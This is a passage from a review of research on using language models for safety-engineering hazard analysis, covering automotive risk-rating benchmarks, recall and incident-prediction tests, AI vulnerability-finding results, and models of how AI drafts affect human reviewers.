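The model can easily identify the people at risk because the case description includes who is nearby and whether the car has a driver. Describing the chain of events is harder because the model has to combine the malfunction with the details of the situation. Wu and colleagues found that models often left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. These details help determine whether a driver could still avoid a collision, so an engineer who rates the risk without them might rate it too low.

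Wu and colleagues score the ratings by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are QM, the rest are divided among ASIL A, B and C, and a model rates every case QM. It is right 60% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

The researchers also wrote a few simple rules for comparison. For example, the rules assign the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base severity on the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The table compares these rules with the 18 combinations of nine models and two prompts.

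| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Simple rules' macro-F1 | Combinations the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.51 | 0.44 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.22 | 0.15 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.26 | 0.17 | 5 of 18 |

The best model beat the rules on every rating, and every combination beat them on exposure. But most combinations did worse than the rules on severity and controllability, even though the rules are simple enough for a student to program in an afternoon. Carmakers would have little reason to rely on a model for these ratings unless an engineer carefully checked them.

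### What happened when models wrote out their reasoning

Both of SAFARI's prompts gave the model three similar cases with the engineers' answers. The second also told it to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Eight of the nine models estimated response time better with the second prompt.

The second prompt made the most dangerous kind of rating error much more common. Of the cases that the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models wrongly marked 14.9% as QM with the first prompt and 41.0% with the second. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a real project, each such error could leave a hazard without the safety measures it needs.

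These differences are large. To turn an ASIL C into QM, a model has to lower the total of the three ratings from 9 to at most 6, or rate one of them zero. Engineers who disagreed by one point on one rating would still assign the hazard an ASIL.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because at least six of the nine models chose the correct ASIL more often when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B improved from 24% to 53%, the highest accuracy of any model. This is probably because QM is a common answer in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more cases right while dismissing more of the serious ones. Anyone who tests a model for this work should therefore report how often it dismisses serious hazards, as well as its accuracy.

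Wu and colleagues do not establish why written reasoning had this effect. Scores for controllability fell sharply, from 0.22 to 0.06 for GPT-5.5. The models may list the ways a driver could brake or steer and then rate the situation as easy to control. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning in general makes ratings worse, because some of the models reason internally under either prompt. It tested only one instruction, and a prompt that set out the standard's criteria for each rating might work better.

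### How far to trust SAFARI's scores

Some of the low scores for the chain of events may reflect problems with the reference answers. In one example, a car is traveling at 40 km/h on an urban road, with a slower car 33 meters ahead. In the engineers' description, the first car accelerates downhill and hits the other. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. Wu and colleagues present this as a failure to preserve context. The model did omit the distance, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so a model could only have guessed that part of the reference answer.

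GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher (0.200) than the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.197), which is also suspicious. If the task mainly measured engineering ability, the gap would probably be larger. The scores may instead depend largely on whether a model includes the particular details that the engineers chose to write down.

Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written descriptions by comparing them with the engineers' answers. Wu and colleagues checked its scores for 180 outputs against those of certified engineers and found strong agreement, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. Because language models sometimes score text from their own model family too highly, the researchers also had GPT-5.5 score the outputs of the two Qwen models in the test. The two sets of scores matched the engineers' about equally well, with correlations differing by at most 0.027.

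This check would not have detected Qwen3.6-Max giving every Qwen output half a point too much, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. The chain-of-events results show no sign of a large bonus, since Qwen3.5-122B scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on them. The severity, exposure, controllability and ASIL scores don't depend on a judge, because a program can compare each rating directly with the engineers' rating.

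The ratings in the answer key seem fairly consistent. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But the two had first practiced together on difficult examples, and they were reviewing existing analyses rather than writing their own. Engineers from another company might rate controllability differently. Wu and colleagues did not have outside engineers rate the test cases, so it is unclear how much of the models' low score reflects poor judgment rather than unfamiliar conventions.

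Testing only one malfunction, unintended acceleration, further limits the results. A model that rates it badly might do better or worse with failing brakes or a battery fire. Siddique reports that Bharadwaj and colleagues, in the benchmark *From hallucinations to hazards* (2025), found large differences in performance between categories of hazard. If so, a team can't infer much from a model's average score on cars about how it will perform on a new kind of machine.

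### Finding hazards and rating them

SAFARI's results resemble those of Collier's trial, in which professionals thought much better of ChatGPT's lists of failure modes than of its scores. The evidence that models are bad at rating hazards is stronger than the evidence that they are good at finding them. The evidence on rating includes recent models, thousands of industrial cases and errors too large to explain as ordinary disagreement between experts.

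The evidence that models are good at finding hazards is more mixed. In the HAZOP study, most of the scenarios were invalid. IBM's models found few failure locations unless they had access to FMEAs of similar equipment. Qi and colleagues got their best results when experts worked with ChatGPT, and SAFARI gave the models the hazard instead of asking them to find it. A model may still suggest important hazards that a team has overlooked, but these comparisons don't show how often it would do so for an unfamiliar machine.

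For a novel design, finding hazards matters more than rating them. Engineers can use a model's list without its scores and decide for themselves what to fix first. They would have little experience to base their own ratings on, but they could test the most worrying cases. If the list left out a hazard because the model rated it low, they would have no reason to test it.

### Which weaknesses may persist

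Newer models have overcome some of the problems in the older studies. Early versions of ChatGPT could not accept a drawing of a control structure, but GPT-4o could. A comparison from 2023 or 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how many hazards a current model would miss.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the use of language models in safety engineering. It found other problems across many studies: models missed rare hazards, wrote generic or duplicate entries, relied on unstated assumptions and suggested weak remedies. The review doesn't measure how common these problems are in the latest models, and 26 of the papers discussed ideas without fully implementing them. SAFARI is better evidence that models still omitted important details and misjudged risks in 2026, though more capable models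 have come out since and might score higher.

General ability may not close the whole gap. A model can learn the wording of ISO 26262 from public sources, but it can't learn how a company's engineers apply the controllability scale unless someone gives it their past decisions or written criteria. Gangopadhyay and colleagues make a similar point about medical devices, where much of the important knowledge is in private design documents, complaints and test reports. For a novel design, some of that information doesn't exist yet.

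Public test cases could also make new models look better than they are. The researchers who tested GPT-4o acknowledge that it may have seen the *STPA Handbook*'s wheel-brake example during training. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend private or newly written cases, with reference analyses by experts. They also recommend counting duplicates and unsupported claims and measuring how much work the review takes. SAFARI's cases came from private projects, but Wu and colleagues have made the dataset available, so future models may train on it.

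Researchers could write a new case around a novel design so that a model couldn't repeat a published analysis. But the engineers writing the answer key would have no failure history to draw on, so their list of hazards would probably have more gaps than one for a familiar pump or brake.

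## Tests against failures that really happened

A hazard list can also be compared with failures in service, which include hazards that no analyst thought of. This retrospective test therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether an AI-written catalog could replace failure history. In the London hospital study, the human teams' lists covered 59% of the incidents staff had reported. Tests of language models so far are much harder to interpret.

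### Lists with and without the record

Makers of cars and car equipment in the US must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the recalls. *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) examined what these records add to a chatbot's list of defects. The recalls for child car seats contained 262 distinct defect-consequence pairs, and those for brake lights 234. Renu uploaded them to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the top ten defects of each product, with their consequences, severity, failure modes and root causes. Renu then told Copilot to ignore the file and write the same kind of list from general knowledge.

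The lists based on recalls were more specific. For child seats, Copilot listed "buckle engagement failure" and "excessive buckle release force" as separate defects, while the list from general knowledge had "defective chest clips". The recall-based list also described cracks in the plastic shell that can make the seat fail in a crash, where the general list had a weak frame that breaks under stress. Copilot gave fewer alternatives joined by "or" when it based root causes on recalls. Renu takes this as a sign of greater confidence, though the defect descriptions may simply have narrowed the possible causes.

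This is weak evidence. It covers two familiar products, and one person compared the lists by reading them. Copilot was told to ignore the file when it wrote the second list, but the file was still in the conversation and may have influenced that list. Renu also didn't count how many of the recalled defects appeared on the list from general knowledge. That count would have been the more useful result, because an engineer with a novel design can only get a list from general knowledge.

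*From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at IBM in which a small model listed the failure locations of 12 types of equipment, both without documents and with a guide to the equipment. The guide raised the model's recall from 0.11 to 0.84 and its precision from 0.05 to 0.99. But the researchers had written the guides themselves and included the failure locations, so the test shows that the model could extract answers from about 26 pages of text. Nobody could write such a guide for a machine whose failure locations are unknown.

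A model can also miss failures that are on public record. In *Augmenting an Incident Dataset with ChatGPT*, Ricketts (2024) asked ChatGPT whether the Boeing 737 had ever had a fuel leak, and ChatGPT said no. Ricketts then connected ChatGPT to 5,136 incident reports about the aircraft. The software retrieved the two reports closest to the question, and ChatGPT now said there had been fuel leaks "on two occasions", as if those two reports were the whole record. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a similar use of past incident records to forecast hazards at US Department of Energy sites.

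The incident reports helped less when Ricketts asked what a hydraulic failure could lead to. ChatGPT described what one crew had done about a loss of hydraulic fluid, but a safety engineer would have wanted a list of possible consequences. Ricketts used an early version of ChatGPT, and a current model would very likely answer both questions better, though retrieval can still only supply what somebody has already reported.

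### Predicting recalls and incidents

*RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions on a much larger scale, using 6,874 US consumer product recalls from 2000 to 2024, each with a picture of the product. GPT-4o described each picture. A language model then read only the description and chose every hazard that might apply from a fixed list, which included fire, choking and poisoning. A prediction counted as correct if it included the hazard that had led to the recall.

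By this measure, the model was right for 73% of the products. It scored above 90% for choking and crashes but only 32% for poisoning. It rarely predicted poisoning for toys, although many toys were recalled for that reason. Bolanos and colleagues point out that such hazards may not be visible, and a description of a toy's shape and color doesn't reveal lead in the paint.

The 73% is hard to interpret because the measure doesn't penalize a model for choosing too many hazards. A model that ticked every hazard for every product would score 100%, and one that ticked four out of ten at random would score about 40%. Every product in the test had been recalled, so the test couldn't show how often the model would flag hazards in products that never hurt anyone.

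The categories are also too broad to guide a designer. One recalled product was a pair of kayak storage straps with buckles that could release unexpectedly and drop the kayak on someone. A model given a description of the straps and hooks would get full credit for answering "falling", but the designer already knows that the kayak must not fall and needs to know that this type of buckle can slip.

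In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for more detail. The models wrote incident scenarios for a given outcome, such as a diverted flight. Each scenario combined factors such as the weather, the phase of flight and the faulty component with a short narrative. The researchers had set aside 1,993 real reports from NASA's collection of aviation incidents for testing. For each scenario, they found the report with the most similar factors and calculated the distance between the two. The distance is 1 minus the overlap between their factors, calculated as Tetteh's tool does for words, so identical factors give a distance of 0.

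The best practical setup, a version of Llama given three past reports as examples, had an average distance of 0.54, against 0.80 for the same model without examples. It did better than picking factors at random, but did not differ significantly from older search algorithms that use no language model.

The comparison looks for a real incident near each of the model's scenarios, so it measures whether the scenarios are realistic, not how many real incidents the model anticipated. A model that wrote the same common incident 20 times would do well. A scenario unlike any report would do badly, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge, even if it described a real danger that had not yet caused an incident, and such scenarios matter most for a novel design.

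### Memory and foresight

A more basic flaw in all of these tests is that the failures may have been in the model's training data. Recall notices, aviation incident reports and the news stories about them are public. Collier's FMEA trial has the same flaw, since all its products had already been through large recalls. A model that names the right hazard may be repeating a reported outcome, which a designer of something new can't rely on.

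Suppose a test has 100 past failures and the model has read about 60 of them. It names 90% of those 60, but only 30% of the 40 that it has never encountered. Its score is

0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 66 out of 100

The better estimate is that the model would find less than a third of a new machine's failures, though an engineer who saw this score might expect it to find two thirds.

A model can fairly use general engineering knowledge in these tests, such as that connectors corrode and that metal cracks where stress concentrates. A catalog is useful because its author remembers such things. But memory of the particular case spoils the test. If someone asked a current model about lithium-ion batteries in an airliner, it would probably mention that one overheating cell can set off its neighbors. This wouldn't show that it could have warned Boeing, because it has presumably read about the 787 fires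 and the investigations that followed. In 2010, before the fires, it would have had to connect laptop recalls with an aircraft battery on its own.

Researchers can reduce the problem by removing names and dates, but a distinctive product is easy to recognize from its description. They could train a model only on text from before the failures, but this would be expensive, and the model might be much weaker with less text to learn from. They can also use failures that happened after the model's training ended, although a new recall of an old product may repeat an earlier one.

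The person who writes the question can also introduce hindsight. Someone who knows that the water heater failed because its thermometer was at the bottom of the tank is likely to mention the thermometer's position. An engineer describing the same heater before the failure might have left that out as unimportant.

### How to run a sound test

The way to exclude both kinds of hindsight is to collect the predictions before the failures happen. Such a test could run as follows.

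1. Researchers choose several designs that are about to enter service and are newer than the model's training data.
2. They give the same documents to the model and to a team of engineers, who work without seeing the model's list. Both lists have the same maximum length, since otherwise the longer one would have an unfair advantage.
3. They freeze both lists, so that nobody can add to them later.
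4. They wait while the designs accumulate service experience, and collect the recalls, incident reports and warranty claims.
5. Judges who don't know which list is which decide whether each failure was on it. They follow rules written in advance about how specific an entry has to be. For the water heater, "water may overheat" should not count as a prediction of a corroded connector.

Publishing a hash of a list, a short code computed from its text, is an easy way to freeze the list without revealing it. Changing the text changes the code, so anyone can check that a list revealed later matches the hash. The AI company Anthropic publishes hashes of individual security flaws that its models have found in other people's software, and reveals the details later (Anthropic, 2026). Its disclosure dashboard says that the date next to a hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than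 the date the hash was first listed. In a test of hazard lists, an outside party should record the date.

Suppose 20 designs go through such a test, and after three years they have had 30 different failures.

| | Engineers listed it | Engineers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed it | 14 | 7 |
| Model missed it | 4 | 5 |

The model anticipated 21 of the 30 failures (70%) and the engineers 18 (60%). The difference comes from the 11 failures that only one of them listed, seven by the model and four by the engineers. If the two were equally good, the model would still account for at least seven of these 11 by chance about 27% of the time, so even this test would be too small to show that the model is better. It would give a good idea of how much the two lists complement each other, since together they covered 25 failures, and it would identify the five failures that both missed.

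The hardest problem is deciding what to do with the lists during the wait. If the engineers responsible for the design read them and remove the hazards, those failures never happen, and the researchers can't credit the lists with predicting them. If the researchers keep the lists secret, people may be hurt by a hazard that somebody had written down. A reasonable compromise would be to have an independent safety reviewer read both lists at the start and report anything serious to the engineers. If a test then confirmed a reported hazard, the researchers would count it as a separate kind of success.

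Such a test would also reveal little about rare disasters, which are unlikely to happen within three years in 20 designs. Engineers would be using much newer models by the time the results arrived, though products that sell in large numbers and fail early would give the fastest answers. But the test would estimate how many of a new design's early failures a model can name in advance, which no existing study measures.

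No trial of this kind seems to have been published. Mascia and colleagues came fairly close because they withheld the test reports from the models during the experiment. But they drew those reports at random from an existing public collection, so the reports could have been in the models' original training data, and no human team wrote scenarios for comparison.

### Flaws that a computer can confirm

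In software security, researchers can check a prediction without waiting for an accident. If a model reports a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program that an attacker could misuse, a tester can usually run the program in a safe environment and see whether the fault occurs. Memorization is also less of a problem, because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody had noticed, even if it has read the program's code.

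In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Its dashboard for November 2, 2026 shows these totals for Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
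| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a far higher precision than any hazard analysis study has found for a model working without reference documents. But they had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and the sample wasn't random because Anthropic prioritizes the more serious ones. The 94.2% also includes real flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 3,225 went to them without the outside check.

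Critics have interpreted the same data much more pessimistically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 fixes include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 are the entries with the status "fixed". Neither number measures how many findings were correct, because a real flaw can wait months for a repair.

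The models were worse at judging how serious a flaw was. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had by May checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved that rating, so 28% of the findings were real flaws that the model had overrated. Collier's graders and the tests on car hazards found the same weakness, although in the car tests the more dangerous errors were underestimates.

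On November 5, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that they accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but had exaggerated how serious most of them were, partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

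Adopting a model's remedies can be risky. The one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg also says that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. A list of findings can therefore be almost entirely correct and still have little to do with what goes wrong in practice. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) similarly reports that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison. The figure is also ambiguous because the search was meant to prevent harm, and a flaw that maintainers fix in time may never cause any.

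### How many flaws the models missed

The high confirmation rate doesn't show that the lists are complete. In early May, Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort afterwards found 18 more, all of medium severity or lower. One had been in the code for 25 years, so at least that one was present when Mythos Preview examined it.

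It is also uncertain how much better the newest models are at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws. No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations had published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

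Epoch AI sees the small number of false alarms as a clearer advantage. It attributes this partly to the model's ability to test its findings, since a flaw is real if the model can make the predicted fault occur. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

Mozilla's experience supports the recombination argument. The model recognized familiar kinds of mistakes in places where experts had overlooked them, sometimes for many years. An engineer would want a hazard catalog for a new machine built from known parts to catch familiar failures in the same way, and these results make it more plausible that a strong model could produce one. They provide little evidence about whether a model could identify failure mechanisms that nobody has described.

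### What carries over to physical designs

A program's code describes almost everything the program will do, but a drawing of a water heater leaves out much of what determines how the heater will fail, such as the minerals in the local water, the installer's care and the state of the connectors after ten years. A model given the drawing has to guess at these conditions, so however well it reasons, it has less information about possible failures than a model given code.

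An AI system also can't test its guesses about machines as easily as its guesses about software. In software, checking a wrong claim may take a few minutes of computing time. To check whether a connector corrodes, engineers might need to keep it in a humid chamber for months, and to check whether a tank can burst, they may have to destroy one. The low rate of false alarms that Epoch AI describes depends partly on quick feedback, so hazard lists for machines will probably contain more false alarms until engineers find an equally quick way to test them.

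Reviewing the lists would be slower too. Anthropic says human review limits its progress even with six security firms at work, and more than 31,000 of its findings were still waiting for an outside check in November. If a model listed 200 possible hazards for a new machine and each needed a two-day bench test, one engineer would need 400 working days, or more than a year and a half, to test them all. The engineer would have to choose which to test first, and the models' severity ratings are a poor guide.

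Some physical hazards are easy to confirm, however. An engineer can check the water heater's misplaced thermometer in an afternoon by holding a second thermometer at the outlet. A calculation may be enough to show that a beam is too weak, and engineers can run the machine's control software on a computer without the machine. A model could propose hazards like these, test them and discard the false ones, much as it does with code.

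Simulation could extend this to hazards that are too slow or dangerous to test, but it can make an unsafe design look safe. For example, if engineers simulate a water tank as evenly mixed, the thermometer at the bottom will always read the same temperature as the outlet. They would then dismiss a warning about the misplaced thermometer as a false alarm, even though the hazard is real.

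## What happens when people work from an AI draft

In most proposals for using language models in hazard analysis, the model writes a draft and engineers review it. Reviewers notice wrong entries more easily than missing ones, and working from a draft may make the missing hazards even harder to think of.

Researchers from Volvo Cars and elsewhere built one such system. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, had GPT-4 write a complete HARA, which they call a "version zero" for engineers to expand, correct or use for brainstorming. They chose a function that steers a self-driving car around an obstacle, because little public documentation existed that GPT-4 could have learned from. The software sent GPT-4 six prompts in a row, with no human intervention:

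1. List the function's possible malfunctions.
2. Describe 20 different road layouts.
3. Combine the malfunctions with the layouts and describe events that could cause harm.
4. Rate the severity of each event and give a reason.
5. Write a safety goal for every event with a severity above zero.
6. Sort the events into four groups and choose the five most representative of each.

The whole analysis took less than a day. But two of the four groups in the last step contain only low-severity events, so half of the 20 chosen events are minor. Engineers who review only these 20 never see the events that GPT-4 dropped, some of which may be more serious than the ones it kept. An event that GPT-4 wrongly rates as harmless gets no safety goal. Nouri and colleagues evaluated the results only within their own team, so their work doesn't show how many such mistakes an independent reviewer would catch.

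### Four ways a draft can narrow the search

Siddique argues that an AI draft can make reviewers worse at finding hazards than they would be without it. He calls this the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four causes.

The way an AI draft is organized can affect which hazards a reviewer considers. If a draft for a water heater goes through the thermometer, the relay and the heating element in turn, the reviewer will tend to ask how else these parts could fail. Layers of hot and cold water in the tank don't belong to any part, so the reviewer is less likely to think of them.

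Reviewers also have to divide their time between checking the draft's entries and looking for hazards missing from it. Checking produces visible progress and has a clear end, while the search for missing hazards is open-ended and may turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking.

A reviewer who thinks of a new hazard may doubt it and leave it out because the AI didn't list it. Managers who see an AI produce a draft in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis, which makes the other three problems worse.

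These causes are plausible because psychologists have found similar effects elsewhere. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial estimate, and automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Siddique cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to the way attention works, not to mere carelessness. He also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. None of this research measured how safety engineers review a hazard analysis.

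### From 85% to 68%

Siddique turns the argument into a formula. Let *a* be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that a person finds when working alone, and *r* the fraction of the person's ability that remains when they start from the draft. The reviewer keeps everything the AI found and finds some of the rest:

share found = a + (1 − a) × r × h

To get *r*, Siddique multiplies one number for each cause. He assumes that framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the reviewer's view, that 30% of the effort goes into searching, that the reviewer keeps 70% of the hazards the AI didn't list, and that managers cut the time from 40 hours to 24, which leaves 60%:

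r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The reviewer therefore keeps only about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. If a person alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%, then

share found = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

Together, the person and the AI find 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points fewer than the person would have found alone.

Suppose a machine has 20 hazards. A person working alone finds 17 of them. The AI's draft lists 13, which leaves seven for the reviewer to find. If the reviewer found hazards at the same rate as when working alone, they would find about six of the seven, and the final list would have 19 hazards. Under Siddique's assumptions, the reviewer finds an average of 0.6 of the seven, so the final list usually has 13 or 14.

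The reviewer needs to find four of the seven to do as well as a person without AI, so the draft is harmful only if it reduces the reviewer's normal ability by more than about a third. This limit is more useful than the 68% because it doesn't depend on Siddique's four numbers and researchers could test it directly.

### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others. In the first, the AI does only clerical tasks, such as formatting tables and checking references to standards. In the second, several people and an AI each write an analysis without seeing the others', and then a lead analyst merges them. In the third, a person writes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing.

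| Arrangement | People | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 1 | 85% |
| AI drafts, person reviews | 1 | 68% |
| Person analyzes, AI does clerical work | 1 | 84% |
| People and AI work independently | 3 | 88% |
| Person analyzes, then AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

The clerical arrangement comes out slightly below 85% because Siddique allows for a small chance that a task that looks clerical really requires judgment. In the last arrangement, the AI can only add to what the person found. Siddique assumes that seeing the person's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%, and that the person accepts 70% of its correct suggestions:

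share found = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

He concludes that the way people use an AI in safety analysis matters more than which AI they buy.

### How well the numbers hold up

The percentages in the table come from inputs that Siddique chose as plausible illustrations. Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these inputs in safety engineering and calls for experiments to do so. The calculations can still show which assumptions matter and whether the comparison is fair.

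The comparison between draft-first and independent work is unfair because it sets one person reviewing a draft against three people working independently. With three people reviewing the draft, Siddique's formula gives 73%, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 15.

Most of the benefit of independent work also comes from the people. For *k* people and one AI, Siddique's formula with his inputs is

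share found = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a)

The 0.12 stands for the hazards that everyone misses for the same reason. Leaving out the last factor gives the result without the AI.

| People working independently | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 87.9% |

For a team of three, the AI adds only about 0.15 percentage points, because three people already find nearly everything except the 12% of hazards that neither they nor the AI can find. Adding more people wouldn't raise the result above 88%, so the outcome depends largely on the assumed size of the shared blind spots. A second AI would also help little if it missed the same hazards as the first.

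The first row is inconsistent with Siddique's other figures, because this formula implies that one person without AI finds 77.5% of the hazards and he assumes 85% everywhere else. One person and an AI working independently find less than 85% but well over 77.5%. An independent AI analysis might therefore be worth much more to a small company with a single safety engineer than to a team of three.

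Siddique also appears to have miscalculated how good an AI must be before draft-first work stops being harmful. He puts the threshold at 74%, but with an AI that finds 74% of the hazards, his formula gives a final result of 76%, still far below 85%. The correct threshold is about 84%, so under his assumptions the AI has to be nearly as good as the person before its draft is safe to start from.

His 90% figure for having the person go first leaves out time pressure, although he expects some. If managers cut the person's time by 15%, the cut he suggests for independent work, the figure falls to 81%. A company that asks engineers to write their own analysis first would benefit only if it also gave them the time to do it.

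Another questionable assumption is that someone who spends 30% of the usual effort searching will find only 30% as many hazards. People probably find the obvious hazards early and then slow down. If each hour uncovers the same fraction of the remaining hazards, someone who finds 85% of them in the full time would find 43% in the first 30% of that time, not 26%. Correcting for this in both the divided effort and the shorter schedule raises the estimate for draft-first work only from 68% to 71%, so the mistake makes little difference.

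The division of effort has the largest effect. Without any of the four effects, the person and the AI would together find 95% of the hazards. Framing lowers this to 89%, and the time spent on checking then lowers it to 72%. Self-doubt and the shorter schedule together take off another four points. If Siddique is roughly right about how reviewers spend their time, the most useful remedy would be to set aside hours for searching, during which nobody may work on the draft's entries.

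### Experiments with engineering students

To test this theory, researchers could give some experienced safety engineers an AI draft and have others start from nothing. No such experiment seems to have been published, but there is one with students. Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to review a design, with or without ChatGPT, for hazards to the workers who would build it. Students with ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards.

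This is good evidence that ChatGPT helps beginners, but it doesn't contradict Siddique. His formula predicts that a draft will help anyone who is much worse at the task than the AI. For example, a student who finds 48% of the hazards alone would find 67%, also a 40% increase, when starting from a draft by an AI that finds 65%. The student would do better even though the draft had made them almost stop looking for hazards themselves. Uddin and colleagues point out that designers often know little about work on a construction site, and students presumably know even less.

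To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to count the hazards that engineers find and ChatGPT did not list. Suppose a machine has 20 known hazards and the draft lists 13 of them. Engineers without the draft find 17 hazards on average, including six of the seven that the draft omits. If engineers with the draft find only three of those seven, the draft has halved the number of omitted hazards they find, and their lists are shorter overall (16 hazards against 17). If they find five, their lists are longer (18 hazards) and the draft has helped. The researchers could repeat the test with a second group that gets an hour to search before seeing the draft.

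*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports one comparison in which experts who used an AI tool did produce a less complete list of hazards than experts alone, as Siddique would expect. Fraunhofer IKS tried its checkpoint-based tool on a workplace where people and machines work together, and gave the language model relevant safety documents. Using the tool took experts less effort than a traditional workshop and produced better results than an ordinary chatbot. The trial covered one limited case and doesn't show whether the list was less complete because the draft narrowed the experts' search or because they spent less time on it.

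Evidence about who defers to an AI comes from another field, cybersecurity. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people worked with a language model on tasks such as detecting phishing messages. Their comments suggested a risk of over-reliance, particularly among those who weren't confident in their own knowledge and went along with the model's suggestions. Thomas worried similarly about beginners who receive plausible but wrong STPA results.

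If safety engineers behave the same way, the problem could be worse for novel designs, because even a senior engineer has little relevant experience to check the draft against.

But people working alone also find a smaller share of the hazards when a design is novel. If an engineer would find only 50% of a new machine's hazards and the AI 65%, a draft would help even under Siddique's pessimistic assumptions. If the AI found only 30%, an engineer working from its draft would find about 33%, much less than they would find alone. So whether a team should start from a draft depends on how the AI compares with that team on that kind of machine, which is hard to predict for a design with no failure history.

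### Letting people write first

Some researchers have the analyst, rather than the AI, produce the first draft. Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, argue that a human analyst should drive the analysis, with the AI as a "co-pilot". Their method uses fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and branch downward into its possible causes. The analyst draws the tree, and a language model suggests further causes for events already on it. They apply the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane.

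For the water heater, the unwanted event is outlet water above 90 °C. An engineer might draw two branches below it, "relay sticks closed" and "thermometer reads too low". Under the second branch, the AI might usefully suggest a corroded connector or a thermometer that has come loose from the tank. But if the engineer has assumed that the thermometer measures the outlet water, the tree has no branch for a thermometer that correctly measures colder water at the bottom of the tank. An AI that only extends existing branches may never add that branch.

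Siddique raises this problem too, and expects the method's value to depend on how strongly the engineer's division of the system constrains the AI. Engineers could reduce the constraint by also giving the AI the design documents without the tree and comparing the two analyses.

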